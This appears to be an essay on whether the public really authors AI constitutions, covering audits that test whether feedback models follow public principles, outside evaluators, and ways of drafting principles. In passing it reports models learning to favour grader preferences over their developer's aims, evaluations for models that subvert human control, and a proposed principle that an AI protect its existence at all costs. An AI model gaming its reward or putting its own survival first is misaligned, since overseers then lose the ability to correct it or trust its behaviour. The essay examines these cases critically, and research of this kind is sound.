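Having control also takes more than making a difference to outcomes. Ingham (2015), in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, shows that a government bound by the norms all its citizens share can respond to them perversely. In an AI version of the example, an assistant asked about a disputed medical treatment can report where the evidence points, set out the rival views without a verdict, or decline to answer. The developer most prefers declining and least prefers setting out the rival views, but it has promised to respect every principle that both of two groups accept. Both groups accept that the assistant must give some answer, and the second group also wants it to set out the rival views without a verdict. The shared principle rules out declining, so the developer has the assistant report the evidence.

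Then the second group changes its mind. It now insists on the evidence and rejects the general principle as too lax, because that principle would allow an answer without evidence. The groups no longer share a principle that rules out declining, so the assistant declines. The second group now wants what the assistant was already doing, but its change of mind has made the assistant stop. Ingham proves that popular control as Pettit models it will either sometimes respond in this way or let a single citizen dictate policy. A different text would have produced a different model here, but the citizens were hardly in control, because control requires the model to change in the direction they ask for.

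The endorsement view can be defended if the endorsement has consequences. Suppose the assembly had tried out the finished model, and the developer had promised not to release it without the assembly's approval. A refusal would then have changed the outcome even though the text did not. The members would have governed to that extent, but through their decision on the model. Their approval of the text, which affected nothing, would still count for very little.

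### OpenAI's survey and the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* exercise of August 2025 resembles the thought experiment more than its organisers probably intended. To test whether people who had ranked candidate answers agreed with its Model Spec, the company gave the document to a reasoning model, the Model Spec Ranker, and had it rank the same answers. When the ranker was GPT-5 Thinking, participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

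The 80 per cent agreement may reflect GPT-5's own preferences as much as the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the document, but does not report how often the same model agrees with participants without the document. If it would have agreed nearly as often, the result shows that people like GPT-5's default preferences, and the Model Spec's wording may have had little effect.

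One part of the method does depend on the wording. In an automated procedure, a reasoning model proposed amendments, and the ranker applied the amended document to test whether its agreement with participants improved. An amendment that the ranker ignored would have shown no improvement, so the procedure favoured wording that at least one model responds to. OpenAI warns that a different base model could give different results. It also says it is less likely to adopt amendments higher in its hierarchy of instructions, especially those to the platform's own rules, so public influence was weakest on the rules that matter most to the company.

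The exercise changed the document, but whether it changed any model is unknown because OpenAI reported no comparison of a model's behaviour before and after the amendments. OpenAI notes in its announcement that finding out whether an amendment reflects what people wanted would require asking them about it and about "its downstream effects on model behavior". It also says that its baseline answers came from before its latest safety training and so don't represent its current models. OpenAI had introduced the project by saying that a model's defaults are powerful and that it wanted the public's help in shaping them. By that standard, the participants' influence is unproven, but it would be unfair to call their participation symbolic because some of the text did change.

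### Losing a vote

People often accept decisions they dislike if they think the process was fair, which political scientists call losers' consent. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could encourage it. They recruited 181 people online and showed them policy proposals on the minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and priority for domestic workers. Some participants spoke to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Some explored a chart that arranged other people by their predicted support for each proposal and played recordings of them describing their experiences. Participants did one, both or neither of these activities, so that the researchers could separate their effects. They then saw a decision on each proposal.

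All participants encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who used the chart still rated the decisions as more legitimate, trusted the process more and understood other people's views better. They did not consistently become more curious about the others or more willing to engage with them.

This is encouraging for public authorship if the process has real influence, since citizens who lose a vote on a principle might accept the result after hearing why others wanted it. But the study measured perceived legitimacy, which is close to Abiri's sociological kind, and its experimental decisions changed nobody's wages. People can evidently come to see a process as more legitimate even when it has no effect on policy. A developer could use the same software to make citizens feel better about a constitution that its feedback model ignores.

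Being outvoted is also different from winning a vote and having a feedback model ignore the result. Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test": under a legitimate state, people harmed by an unwelcome decision, such as a zoning change that lowers the value of their house, can regard it as bad luck and have no reason to resent it as another's will. A citizen outvoted in a fair assembly can take that attitude, but one whose principle is adopted and then has no effect on training can't, at least if the developer could have chosen a feedback model that followed it. When an assembly's text has no effect, the majority and the minority have both lost, and neither lost to the other. A better test for public constitutions would be to tell participants that their text had no effect and then ask whether they still accepted the result.

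### A standard for complaints

A constitution that fails to steer training is still a public document. Anyone can compare a model's answers with it, as Ahmed's team did with the companies' own specifications, and use the discrepancies to embarrass the developer or press for a change. If a law gives the text force, people can also sue. Abiri proposes AI courts where someone who believes that an AI system has violated a principle could bring a case.

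The weak point is the remedy. *Public Constitutional AI* accepts that developers can't constantly retrain models already in use, so a ruling would mainly guide the training of later ones, where a feedback model might neglect it as easily as the original text. Financial consequences are a more dependable remedy, provided they depend on more than whether a company trained on the constitution. Abiri suggests either fines for companies that fail to train on it or a liability shield for those that can show they did. The shield would protect a company even if its feedback model had ignored the wording, and a person harmed by the company's model might lose their claim.

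Penalising companies for what their models do would work much better. A company that had to pay whenever its assistant broke a public rule would have reason to look for any method that prevented this, whether a different feedback model, more training examples or a filter on the finished answers. The public's text would then shape behaviour even if its wording never changed a preference label, and premise 5 would no longer apply, because citizens would have influence through the courts. In the United States, such a law might conflict with the First Amendment. Abiri notes that a duty to train on prescribed principles could count as compelled speech, though judges could also see it as protecting the quality of public debate.

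The wording would also have to change. An instruction such as "Choose the response that is most respectful" suits a feedback model comparing two answers, but a single answer can't break it, because the instruction sets no minimum. A court or a journalist could check an answer against "The assistant must not reveal a private person's home address", and citizens who want a standard they can enforce would need to write more sentences like it.

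## Sensitivity audits as a condition of legitimacy

Some reply to the charge that public authorship is decorative by proposing a requirement. A developer may say that a model follows rules the public wrote only if a published test shows that the system responds to those rules. Courts and journalists can check a model's answers only after its release, but a developer can find out much earlier whether the public's text affects training. On this view, the finding that some feedback models ignore the wording is a reason to test each one before relying on it.

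A developer can avoid the audit requirement by saying only that it collected ideas from 1,000 people. If it says that the public decided how its assistant behaves, it is making a causal claim that outsiders cannot check. Participants in the 2023 exercise had no way to find out how much they had influenced the model.

The audit tests for the influence that Pettit's account of control requires, but passing it would not by itself make a constitution legitimate. A feedback model could faithfully apply a text from which the developer had removed every inconvenient idea, so other checks have to establish that the drafting was fair.

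### Running the audit

The auditor first freezes everything except the principles: the version of the feedback model, the prompt that surrounds each principle, any later adjustment to the labels, and the pairs of answers. A sealed copy goes to a third party before anyone sees a result. Some pairs should be a random sample of the developer's training data, to show how often a principle matters in practice. The auditor writes the others so that a particular principle clearly applies.

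Participants then mark which answer in each written pair fits the principle better, and the auditor drops any pair they disagree on. Without these marks, nobody could tell whether a changed verdict was an improvement. With 40 principles, 200 pairs for each and three people per pair, the marking takes about 400 hours at a minute a pair, or four hours each for 100 participants.

Next, the feedback model labels the pairs under four conditions: with no principle, with the participants' wording, with a paraphrase, and with the opposite. Participants first confirm that the paraphrase keeps their meaning and that the opposite really makes the other answer correct. Every condition runs three times, to measure how often verdicts change by chance, and each pair appears in both orders because some judges favour a position:

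40 × 200 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 192,000 labels

That is slightly more than the number of harmlessness labels in the 2022 method, so the audit takes about as much computing as labelling one training dataset. The auditor records the probability the feedback model assigns to each answer as well as its verdict, to catch changes too small to reverse the verdict.

Forty principles also form 780 pairs, too many to test thoroughly. Participants could choose the 30 or so conflicts they care most about and say which principle should win in each, or that they have not decided. If the developer shows the feedback model several principles at once, the auditor does the same and checks whether the verdicts follow the participants' priorities. Where participants have not decided, the auditor checks whether one principle consistently wins, which would suggest that the model is applying a priority they did not set.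 If the developer draws one principle at a time, the auditor counts how many labels favor each side of the conflict over many draws.

The most expensive step is training models on different texts. One group learns from the public's constitution, a second from a paraphrase of it, a third from a version with several contested principles inverted, and a fourth from the developer's own text. Using three random seeds for each text requires 12 models. A developer could save money by using a small model from the same family, though the result might not carry over to the large one.

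This step is necessary because a change to the text can alter the labels without altering the finished model. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes joint work with OpenAI which found that, as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what OpenAI's leadership said it wanted. Models are unlikely to follow a public assembly's stated preferences more closely. A finished model may also follow a principle that the labels neglect, because revised answers or midtraining documents can teach it. The finished models' behaviour should therefore decide whether a principle is in effect, and the label tests help to explain why.

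Finally, the auditor reports to the participants before the model's release. For each principle, the auditor could show them the sentence they approved, a few pairs of answers, and the feedback model's choices under that sentence and under its opposite, since a table of flip rates would mean little to most of them. The participants then say whether they still endorse the result.

### Forty principles

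Suppose an assembly has written 40 principles and agreed on two limits in advance. A principle passes if the share of verdicts that change is at least 50 percentage points higher after inverting it than after rerunning the original wording, and at most 5 points higher after rewording it. In this invented audit, 24 principles pass. Ten have no effect even when the auditor inverts them, and six change the verdicts when the auditor only rewords them. The table shows, for one principle of each kind, the share of its 200 verdicts that differ from those under the original wording.

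| Change to the prompt | "As unbiased and objective as possible" | "Gives a plain recommendation when asked" | "Most worthwhile" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (rerun) | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Principle removed | 4% | 3% | 22% |
| Principle reworded | 4% | 2% | 19% |
| Principle inverted | 81% | 3% | 64% |

The developer may describe the 24 principles as public rules, as long as the finished models behave accordingly. The principle on objectivity passes even though removing it changes hardly any verdicts, because the feedback model already favoured objective answers. The auditor should still report how many of the 24 have so little effect. If 17 do, the public's wording made a noticeable difference in only seven principles, and readers should have that number when the developer advertises its public constitution. The pass is no longer valid once the developer changes the feedback model.

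The developer should list the ten principles that had no effect as adopted but not in force. The auditor first has to check the test, because the answers in the pairs may not have differed enough. If the test is sound, the problem is in the feedback model, and asking citizens to rewrite a clear sentence would be unfair. The developer can try a different feedback model, train the current one to follow principles, or show that the principles affect the finished model by another route. If none of this works before the planned release, the assembly should decide whether the model may be released under the assembly's name with the gap disclosed.

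For the six unstable principles, the staff who turn sentences into training instructions have more say than the assembly members who wrote them. These principles should go back to the assembly with examples of answers that the feedback model prefers under one wording and rejects under another. Members may find that they meant different things by "worthwhile", and can then define the word or drop it. He and colleagues suggest that constitutional training borrow the legal doctrine that voids overly vague rules, which would give the assembly a reason to strike a principle that no one can define clearly.

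A single score of 24 out of 40 would be easy to abuse. A company could raise it by adding bland principles that any feedback model applies, while the few principles the public cared about most still failed. This is harder to do if the developer has to claim public authority for each principle separately.

### Clearer wording

Rewriting a principle can make its interpretation much more stable. He's team turned 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution into rules that a single answer could meet or break. Five open models judged whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied. On 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule on equal treatment and another on benefiting humanity, that share exceeded 85 per cent.

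The researchers measured disagreement by entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of interpreters who give a particular verdict, and the sum covers the possible verdicts. If the only verdicts are that an answer complies or doesn't, H is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. If one of twelve interpreters dissents, H is 0.41.

To repair a rule, He and colleagues had a small model propose new wordings. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, applied each wording in twelve ways modelled on legal methods of interpretation, such as reading a text narrowly or by its purpose, and they kept the wording on which the twelve interpretations disagreed least. In another version, they trained the rewriting model by reinforcement learning and penalised it for straying far from the original text. They tried this on the five rules with the most disagreement and measured the result on 5,000 new conversations.

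| Original rule | Revised rule | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Respect privacy, property and similar rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
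| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |

Disagreement fell by 72 to 95 per cent. For the rule on threats to humanity, the original figure is equivalent to one dissenter in every conversation, and the revised figure to one dissenter in about every twelfth conversation.

This is a large gain in consistency, but, as with the paraphrase test, a feedback model that ignored the rule would score perfectly. A developer who refined a constitution to minimise disagreement could end up with a text that has little effect on its feedback model's judgements, so each refined principle would need another inversion test.

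Three of the revisions also turned a duty into a prohibition, which may explain part of the gain. People can debate whether a soup recipe respects everyone's privacy, but it clearly doesn't infringe anyone's. The prohibition is easier to agree on because most ordinary answers satisfy it. A court could enforce such a rule, but it doesn't help a feedback model choose between two answers that both satisfy it.

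A prohibition can also require less than the public wanted. If a rule to oppose torture becomes a rule not to condone it, the assistant can stay silent instead of speaking against torture. (The researchers' discussion describes this change in the opposite direction, but their list of rules gives the duty to oppose as the original.) Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most saw no substantial change of meaning in the chosen revisions. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that a revised rule matches the rule-maker's intent. In a public exercise, organizers can ask the people who wrote the rules what they meant, and those people should vote on any refined text.

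The other repair keeps the principle's wording and tells the feedback model how to interpret it. He et al. gave their five models each of the twelve interpretive instructions in turn, using the five rules on which the models had disagreed most. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instruction. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement over a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule on benefiting humanity.

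Without instructions on how to interpret rules, all five models tended to interpret them broadly, though for some rules most of the models preferred narrow interpretations. An instruction to interpret "harm" narrowly or broadly could therefore change verdicts across a whole constitution. A citizens' assembly should probably be the one to choose that instruction, and an audit should test it as if it were another principle.

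### A feedback model that follows principles

Better drafting can't do much for the ten principles that the feedback model ignores. For these, the developer needs a model whose verdicts change when the text changes. *RewardAnything* describes how to train one. Its developers wrote 200 principles for judging a text's content, structure, tone, logic and style, and they set 50 aside for testing. They had four large models score and rank answers under each principle, and treated the rankings as correct where the models mostly agreed. People then checked the test rankings and discarded doubtful ones, which left 1,002.

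The developers then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to reason in writing before it scored and ranked a set of answers. The training penalised it more for confusing a good answer with a bad one than for confusing two of similar quality. On principles it had never seen, it ordered 81.9 per cent of answer pairs correctly, compared with 71.3 per cent before training and 82.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Three conventional reward models scored between 63.0 and 71.4 per cent. Without the written reasoning, the trained model's accuracy fell to 73.9 per cent.

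A version trained and tested without any principles reached 67.4 per cent, well above chance, presumably because a good answer tends to satisfy most principles about good writing. The principles therefore added 14.5 points, a little under half of what the version without them got wrong. So training can make a feedback model respond to stated principles, including new ones, and a developer whose feedback model fails an audit can't claim that nothing better is possible.

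The gain may be smaller on the principles that matter most for public authorship, because a feedback model probably has stronger defaults on harm or religion than on prose style. The four large models that supplied the correct rankings also passed on their own interpretations of each principle, so a model trained this way would follow citizens' sentences as those four models understood them.

In one case, the developers applied the model to safety, using it as the only source of rewards while training Qwen3-8B on 2,000 prompts. They gave it a single long principle that ranked several aims: refuse harmful requests, don't refuse safe ones, and offer gentle alternatives with each refusal. The trained model refused slightly fewer safe requests than before and more often offered an alternative when it refused unsafe ones, so a written principle did shape a finished model through a feedback model.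 But the aims were close to those of any safety-trained assistant, so the case doesn't show what would happen with a principle that went against the model's defaults.

The developers also found that principles worked better with explicit priorities and structured rules. The 2023 public exercise did not ask people to rank their principles. Asking for rankings in such exercises might produce texts that a feedback model can follow more closely.

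### Who would audit, and with what access

Testing the labels requires fairly little access. The auditor must be able to send prompts to the feedback model in the developer's own format, sample the training pairs, and see how the developer adjusts the labels. Comparing rival texts requires more access, since the developer has to train the models under supervision or let the auditor train them. Both tests have to happen before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same point about safety, arguing that tests of only the final version miss problems that arise earlier in development.

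In the autumn of 2026, two companies began to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as other evaluators. The six METR team members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes, though it can require some redactions.

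In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss.

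Under a sensitivity audit on the same terms, citizens might learn that ten principles had failed but not see the verdicts that showed how. The company would have a weaker case for secrecy here. A rival would learn little from knowing that a principle on respect changed 3 per cent of verdicts, although it might learn something from the prompts or the mix of training data. The terms of an audit should therefore specify in advance what the company may not redact, starting with the results for each principle and a set of example verdicts.

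OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors of model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week project. Transluce can request more access during the project, and will publish its requests and whether OpenAI granted them. Transluce takes no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff and can request redactions, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report.

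Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researchers who consider the programme far short of what the company promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it does not provide the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged, but welcomes the choice of assessors.

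The stated purposes of these arrangements concern safety, and it is unclear whether any of them cover feedback models. Transluce will review alignment evaluations that look for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, and its terms don't mention feedback models. Apollo's four areas of work all concern models that subvert human control. Its question about whether training rewards such subversion comes closest to covering feedback models, because the answer may depend on how graders score a model's behaviour. METR's access at Anthropic may be broad enough to include feedback models, but METR is there to assess risk, and a feedback model that disregards citizens' views on political balance poses no obvious danger.

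One of OpenAI's conditions is that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The same condition would be a serious obstacle to a sensitivity audit. A developer has no need to release its feedback model, and if it never does, the public would not see the audit's main findings.

The rules for outside evaluators are still open to change. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) notes that there are no standards yet for evaluators' access or reporting, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this capacity over five years. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report publicly. This approach suits a sensitivity audit, in which the developer might claim that its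 feedback model follows principles 1 to 24 and the auditor would look for evidence that it doesn't.

The auditor should answer to the assembly, because the assembly's authority is at stake. The assembly would therefore choose the auditor, and public money or a fee the company can't withdraw would pay for the work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. An assembly could agree to that if its members received the results from both before and after the repair.

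### What a pass can hide

The limits in the worked example are value choices. If the assembly had required 80 points for inversion instead of 50, the principle on objectivity would have failed by one point. A strict limit on rewording also favours rules that are easy to check over broad ideals, which citizens may value because they leave room for unforeseen cases. The assembly can set the limits before it sees the results, so that the people whose principles are at stake make this political decision. The auditor can publish the full figures so that others can apply their own limits.

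A perfectly stable principle can also fail by chance. Suppose a rerun and a paraphrase each change 5 per cent of 200 verdicts on average. The difference between the two measured rates then has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the principle will exceed the 5-point limit in roughly one test in 90. With 40 such principles, the chance that at least one wrongly fails is about a third. A principle that narrowly fails should be tested again on new pairs.

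A company could also train its feedback model to pass the audit. This is harmless, even desirable, if the model learns to follow principles in general, as the *RewardAnything* model did with the 50 principles it had never seen. It is cheating if the model passes only on the audit's own pairs, or if the company submits one model for the audit and labels its training data with another. The auditor can guard against the first kind of cheating by writing new pairs after the company has frozen the model.

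To catch a substitution, the auditor can take 1,000 labels from the real training data and have the audited model reproduce them. In comparisons by Clifford's team, a model agreed with itself about eight percentage points more often than with another model. With 1,000 labels, the standard error is a little over one point, so the auditor would easily detect a gap of that size.

A feedback model can also respond to a principle's wording and still misapply it. If the "least scary" principle caused the 2023 model's refusal to write a scary story, the feedback model might have done very well on an inversion test, because asking for the scariest response would have reversed its verdicts. The mistake would have been applying a sensible principle to a case its writers hadn't considered. The participants' marks can reveal this only if the pairs include such cases, so some pairs should come from ordinary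 use, where a principle may apply in ways nobody wanted.

A highly responsive feedback model would also follow bad principles. Participants in 2023 proposed that "The AI must protect its existence at all costs", and a feedback model that passed every test would teach that as readily as politeness. Most people would want a feedback model to keep preferring the answer that withholds bomb-making instructions, whatever the constitution said. If it did, the audit would count a principle against helping bomb-makers among the ten without effect, even though the public had got what it asked for.

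The developer could deal with this by declaring some rules fixed before the assembly meets and describing them as its own. The auditor would check that they stayed fixed and leave them out of the count of public rules. Every fixed rule reduces what citizens control, but at least they would know which subjects they couldn't decide. Screening the proposals is harder. He and colleagues point out that public exercises lack good ways to tell bad-faith submissions from unpopular but legitimate minority views. An audit doesn't help with this, since it tests only the principles that survived screening.

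### Participation as paperwork

An audit's records can become a substitute for public influence. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) analyzes 22 documents from three US public projects and describes a "legibility trap". Institutions record participation in categories they have set in advance, and the objections that would constrain them most don't fit those categories.

One case is Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scores families for risk when someone reports child mistreatment. The county called community engagement a priority and counted six meetings about the project. But the people it consulted were staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge, and none of the documents list affected families as participants. Families had objected elsewhere to the treatment of poverty as a sign of risk, but that objection does not appear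 in the official record.

A sensitivity audit could fail in the same way. It can score a request for the most respectful response, but it has no test for a demand to keep the assistant out of primary schools, or not to build it. The results might then be mistaken for a full record of what people said. Better tests wouldn't help, since Pandey and Saxena expect more refined records to filter out the same objections "at a higher resolution". The audit report should therefore also list the proposals that nobody could test, with the developer's answer to each, following Pandey and Saxena's advice that agencies publish demands not to deploy a system.

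They found a partial escape in Oakland, California, where the city council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the advice of a separate privacy commission. They attribute the escape to a power of refusal written into law beforehand, an independent oversight body, a burden of proof on the institution being overseen, and a yearly review. Making the audit a condition of public authority puts the burden of proof on the developer, and repeating it whenever the feedback model changes provides something like the yearly review. The power of refusal and the independent oversight have to come from outside the audit. An assembly would need a right, in law or contract, to withhold its name from the model, and an auditor the company can't dismiss.

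Pandey and Saxena interpreted official documents from cases they chose for their differences. None of the cases concerned an AI constitution, so the study is better evidence of how participation can turn into paperwork than of how often it does. Two details are still useful warnings. Detroit's surveillance ordinance lets the police skip council approval in emergencies that the police define, and a developer's list of fixed rules could create a similar loophole if the developer could add to it after the assembly had voted. In Oakland, the commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents the commission had requested. An assembly that could demand an audit would soon face the same problems if it had nobody to run the audit and no right to the data.

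## Moving public input to other stages

A defender of public authorship can concede that feedback models neglect some principles and propose that the public decide something other than the wording. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, identify opportunities for collective decisions at almost every step of building an AI system. Besides choosing a constitution, people could help decide whether to build the system at all, what data and labels to use, what to train it for, which tests it must pass and how to adjust it once it is in use.

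Bachmann and colleagues also offer a compact way to state what public input has to achieve. They write a system's answer Y to a request X as

Y = f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ)

where P₁ to Pₙ are the preferences that n people or groups have stated. If the system ignores the public, its answers depend only on X. Such a system treats everyone equally, so equal treatment does not prove collective control. Moving public input to another stage helps only if the answers then depend on the preferences, and in a direction people want. One check they propose is to compare the answer a system gives with public input to the answer it gives without it. A system can answer the same request in many ways even when it ignores the public, so the comparison needs repeated runs.

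### Judging answers directly

Citizens could choose between answers instead of writing principles. Their choices would be the preference labels, so no feedback model would have to read a text and premise 3 wouldn't apply. The Montréal image generator learned from choices like these.

At one minute per comparison, 1,000 people could label the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons of the 2022 method in only about three hours each. But one person's taste would then decide each label. Having eleven people label every pair would take each person more than 33 hours.

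Whether citizens gain any power from these choices depends on how the developer treats those choices. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, the people who judge answers for training, in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Under the extension model, annotators stand in for the designers, who may overrule them. OpenAI's InstructGPT project worked largely this way. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants for annotation work who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time.

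Under the evidence model, an annotator's judgement is a reason to believe something, such as that a drug dose is wrong or that a community finds a word offensive. Under the authority model, it is a reason for the developer to act, even if the developer thinks the annotators are mistaken. Coyne compares such annotators to a "mini-legislature". The annotators need to be a random or representative group, and the developer probably has to agree to be bound by their judgements.

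The authority model rules out much ordinary practice. A developer removes the independence that gives annotators' judgements authority if it selects annotators for agreement with its staff, coaches them with worked examples or overrides them when they deviate. In OpenAI's 2025 survey, participants ranked answers freely, but an internal review could set their preferences aside, so by this standard their judgements served as evidence rather than authority.

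Coyne calls it "misattribution" when a company advertises one model and uses another, and warns that it can launder responsibility. If a company says the public decided but keeps control, the public appears to share the blame for harms the company caused. A constitution that the feedback model ignores would have the same effect, even if the company acted in good faith.

Coyne recommends separate training pipelines for different kinds of question, with the public deciding only some of them. Designers can settle the assistant's tone, and medical experts should judge drug doses. He reserves the authority model for matters such as whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. The election question is partly factual, but he thinks refusing to answer it raises questions of democratic legitimacy.

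A different objection is that people may have no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on survey research into "non-attitudes", the answers people give to be cooperative when they hold no opinion. They searched two public datasets for cases where the same person had rated the same or similar material more than once. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harm of two versions of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

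In the PRISM dataset, a fifth of the 683 repeated or nearly repeated ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, the share was over a third, but that figure includes prompts that differed in meaning and deserved different scores. Among prompts with the same meaning, 29 per cent of the ratings differed by more than 15 points.

The researchers examined 44 inconsistent PRISM cases in which the conversation was identical each time. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, all about content such as greetings, where inconsistency does little damage to anyone's values. They classed another 14 as preferences that people had constructed on the spot. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. This kind of inconsistency is more worrying for public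 input because it arises on contested subjects.

Choosing between two answers is easier than scoring one on a 100-point scale. Someone who scores a greeting 50 one day and 100 the next may still prefer it to an insult on both days. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They also extend their objection to the principles behind constitutional AI, so it is not a reason to go back to voting on a constitution's sentences.

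A developer could discard the ratings of inconsistent people, but that would change the result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Age, politics and other traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so the filter would not obviously exclude one demographic group, but it would still favour a stricter view of harm. Legislatures also don't expel members for changing their minds. Under Coyne's authority model, it would be better to give participants time to discuss hard cases and then ask them again.

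Cases also reveal disagreements that principles hide. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) concludes from the PRISM conversations that people who all ask for truthfulness mean different things by it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* proposes combining principles and cases. The software from the 2023 public exercise would generate sample cases from the principles each participant supports, and the participant would decide them. People who chose different principles would also judge cases where those principles conflict. If they reached the same outcome for different reasons, the developer could train on that outcome without settling whose principle was right.

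Even with perfect labels, what a model has already learned still affects its behavior. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tracked how open models balanced competing values during reinforcement learning. They found that the choice of pretrained model and pretraining data had more persistent effects than the choice of feedback dataset or training method. A public that supplies only the feedback may have less influence than whoever picked the starting model. Citizens would also lose the main advantage of a written constitution, since nobody can read 182,831 choices and say what the public decided.

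### Setting the weights

The public could instead decide how much each principle counts. The developer would score each answer separately on principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, then train the model on a weighted sum of the scores. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) gives an example in which a small Qwen model is asked for sexually explicit writing. With a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness, the model refused. With equal weights, it declined to write anything explicit but offered a milder romantic scene. The researchers chose the weights and the example, but the case shows that developers can set a priority with a number, without any model having to interpret a sentence about it.

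The public has already supplied numbers of this kind. OpenAI explains in a later post that participants in its 2025 survey rated six criteria that an answer to a prompt might meet, each from −10 to 10. A negative rating meant the assistant should avoid the behaviour, and the size of the number showed how much the person cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, though nobody else saw or rated those. The ratings are weights for particular prompts, so a developer would still have to work out what they imply for a constitution.

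Weights solve only half of the insensitivity problem. If an answer scores s₁ on one principle and s₂ on the other, and the first has weight w, its total is

w × s₁ + (1 − w) × s₂

If a feedback model ignores the wording and gives the same score under both principles, the weighted total equals that score for any weight w. Public input on the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness would then not change any labels. The weights can affect the labels only if the scores come from people or from a feedback model that responds to the principles.

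The scores also need a common scale. Suppose answer A gets 9 for accessibility and 5 for precision, and answer B gets 4 and 6. With equal weights, A wins by 7 to 5. B wins only if precision has a weight above 0.83, because the accessibility scores are further apart. A developer could change the result by rescaling the precision scores, without changing the public's weights. The scale should therefore be fixed before any vote on weights, and participants should see which answers win at different weights.

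Asking people for numbers instead of sentences does have one advantage, because it can make them choose between priorities. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), AI agents represented simulated people in 1,000 discussions of rules for swarms of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible point because the agents already agreed on a text. When the researchers instead asked agents to divide a fixed budget among four priorities, the agents disagreed. Language models may agree more readily than people do, but the result fits the 2023 exercise, where most statements had wide support and the trade-offs between them were left unresolved. OpenAI acknowledges a similar gap in its survey, whose participants judged each behaviour without weighing one principle against another.

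### Choosing the feedback model

If a feedback model's default preferences determine the labels, the public could choose the feedback model. An assembly might judge 200 cases, compare its verdicts with those of several candidate models, and pick the closest model. No public exercise appears to have offered this choice. OpenAI made the choice alone in 2025, when it used GPT-5 Thinking to apply the Model Spec to answers that participants had ranked.

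The nearest working example is jury learning, which Coyne cites as a clear case of the authority model. Its developers trained a system to predict how each annotator in a dataset would judge a comment. Whoever uses the system then chooses which people or groups should decide, and in what proportion. A community could use it to give the targets of abuse more say over what counts as toxic. The system needs no written principle, so there is no wording to ignore. But somebody must choose the jury, and the system predicts the jurors' votes instead of asking them.

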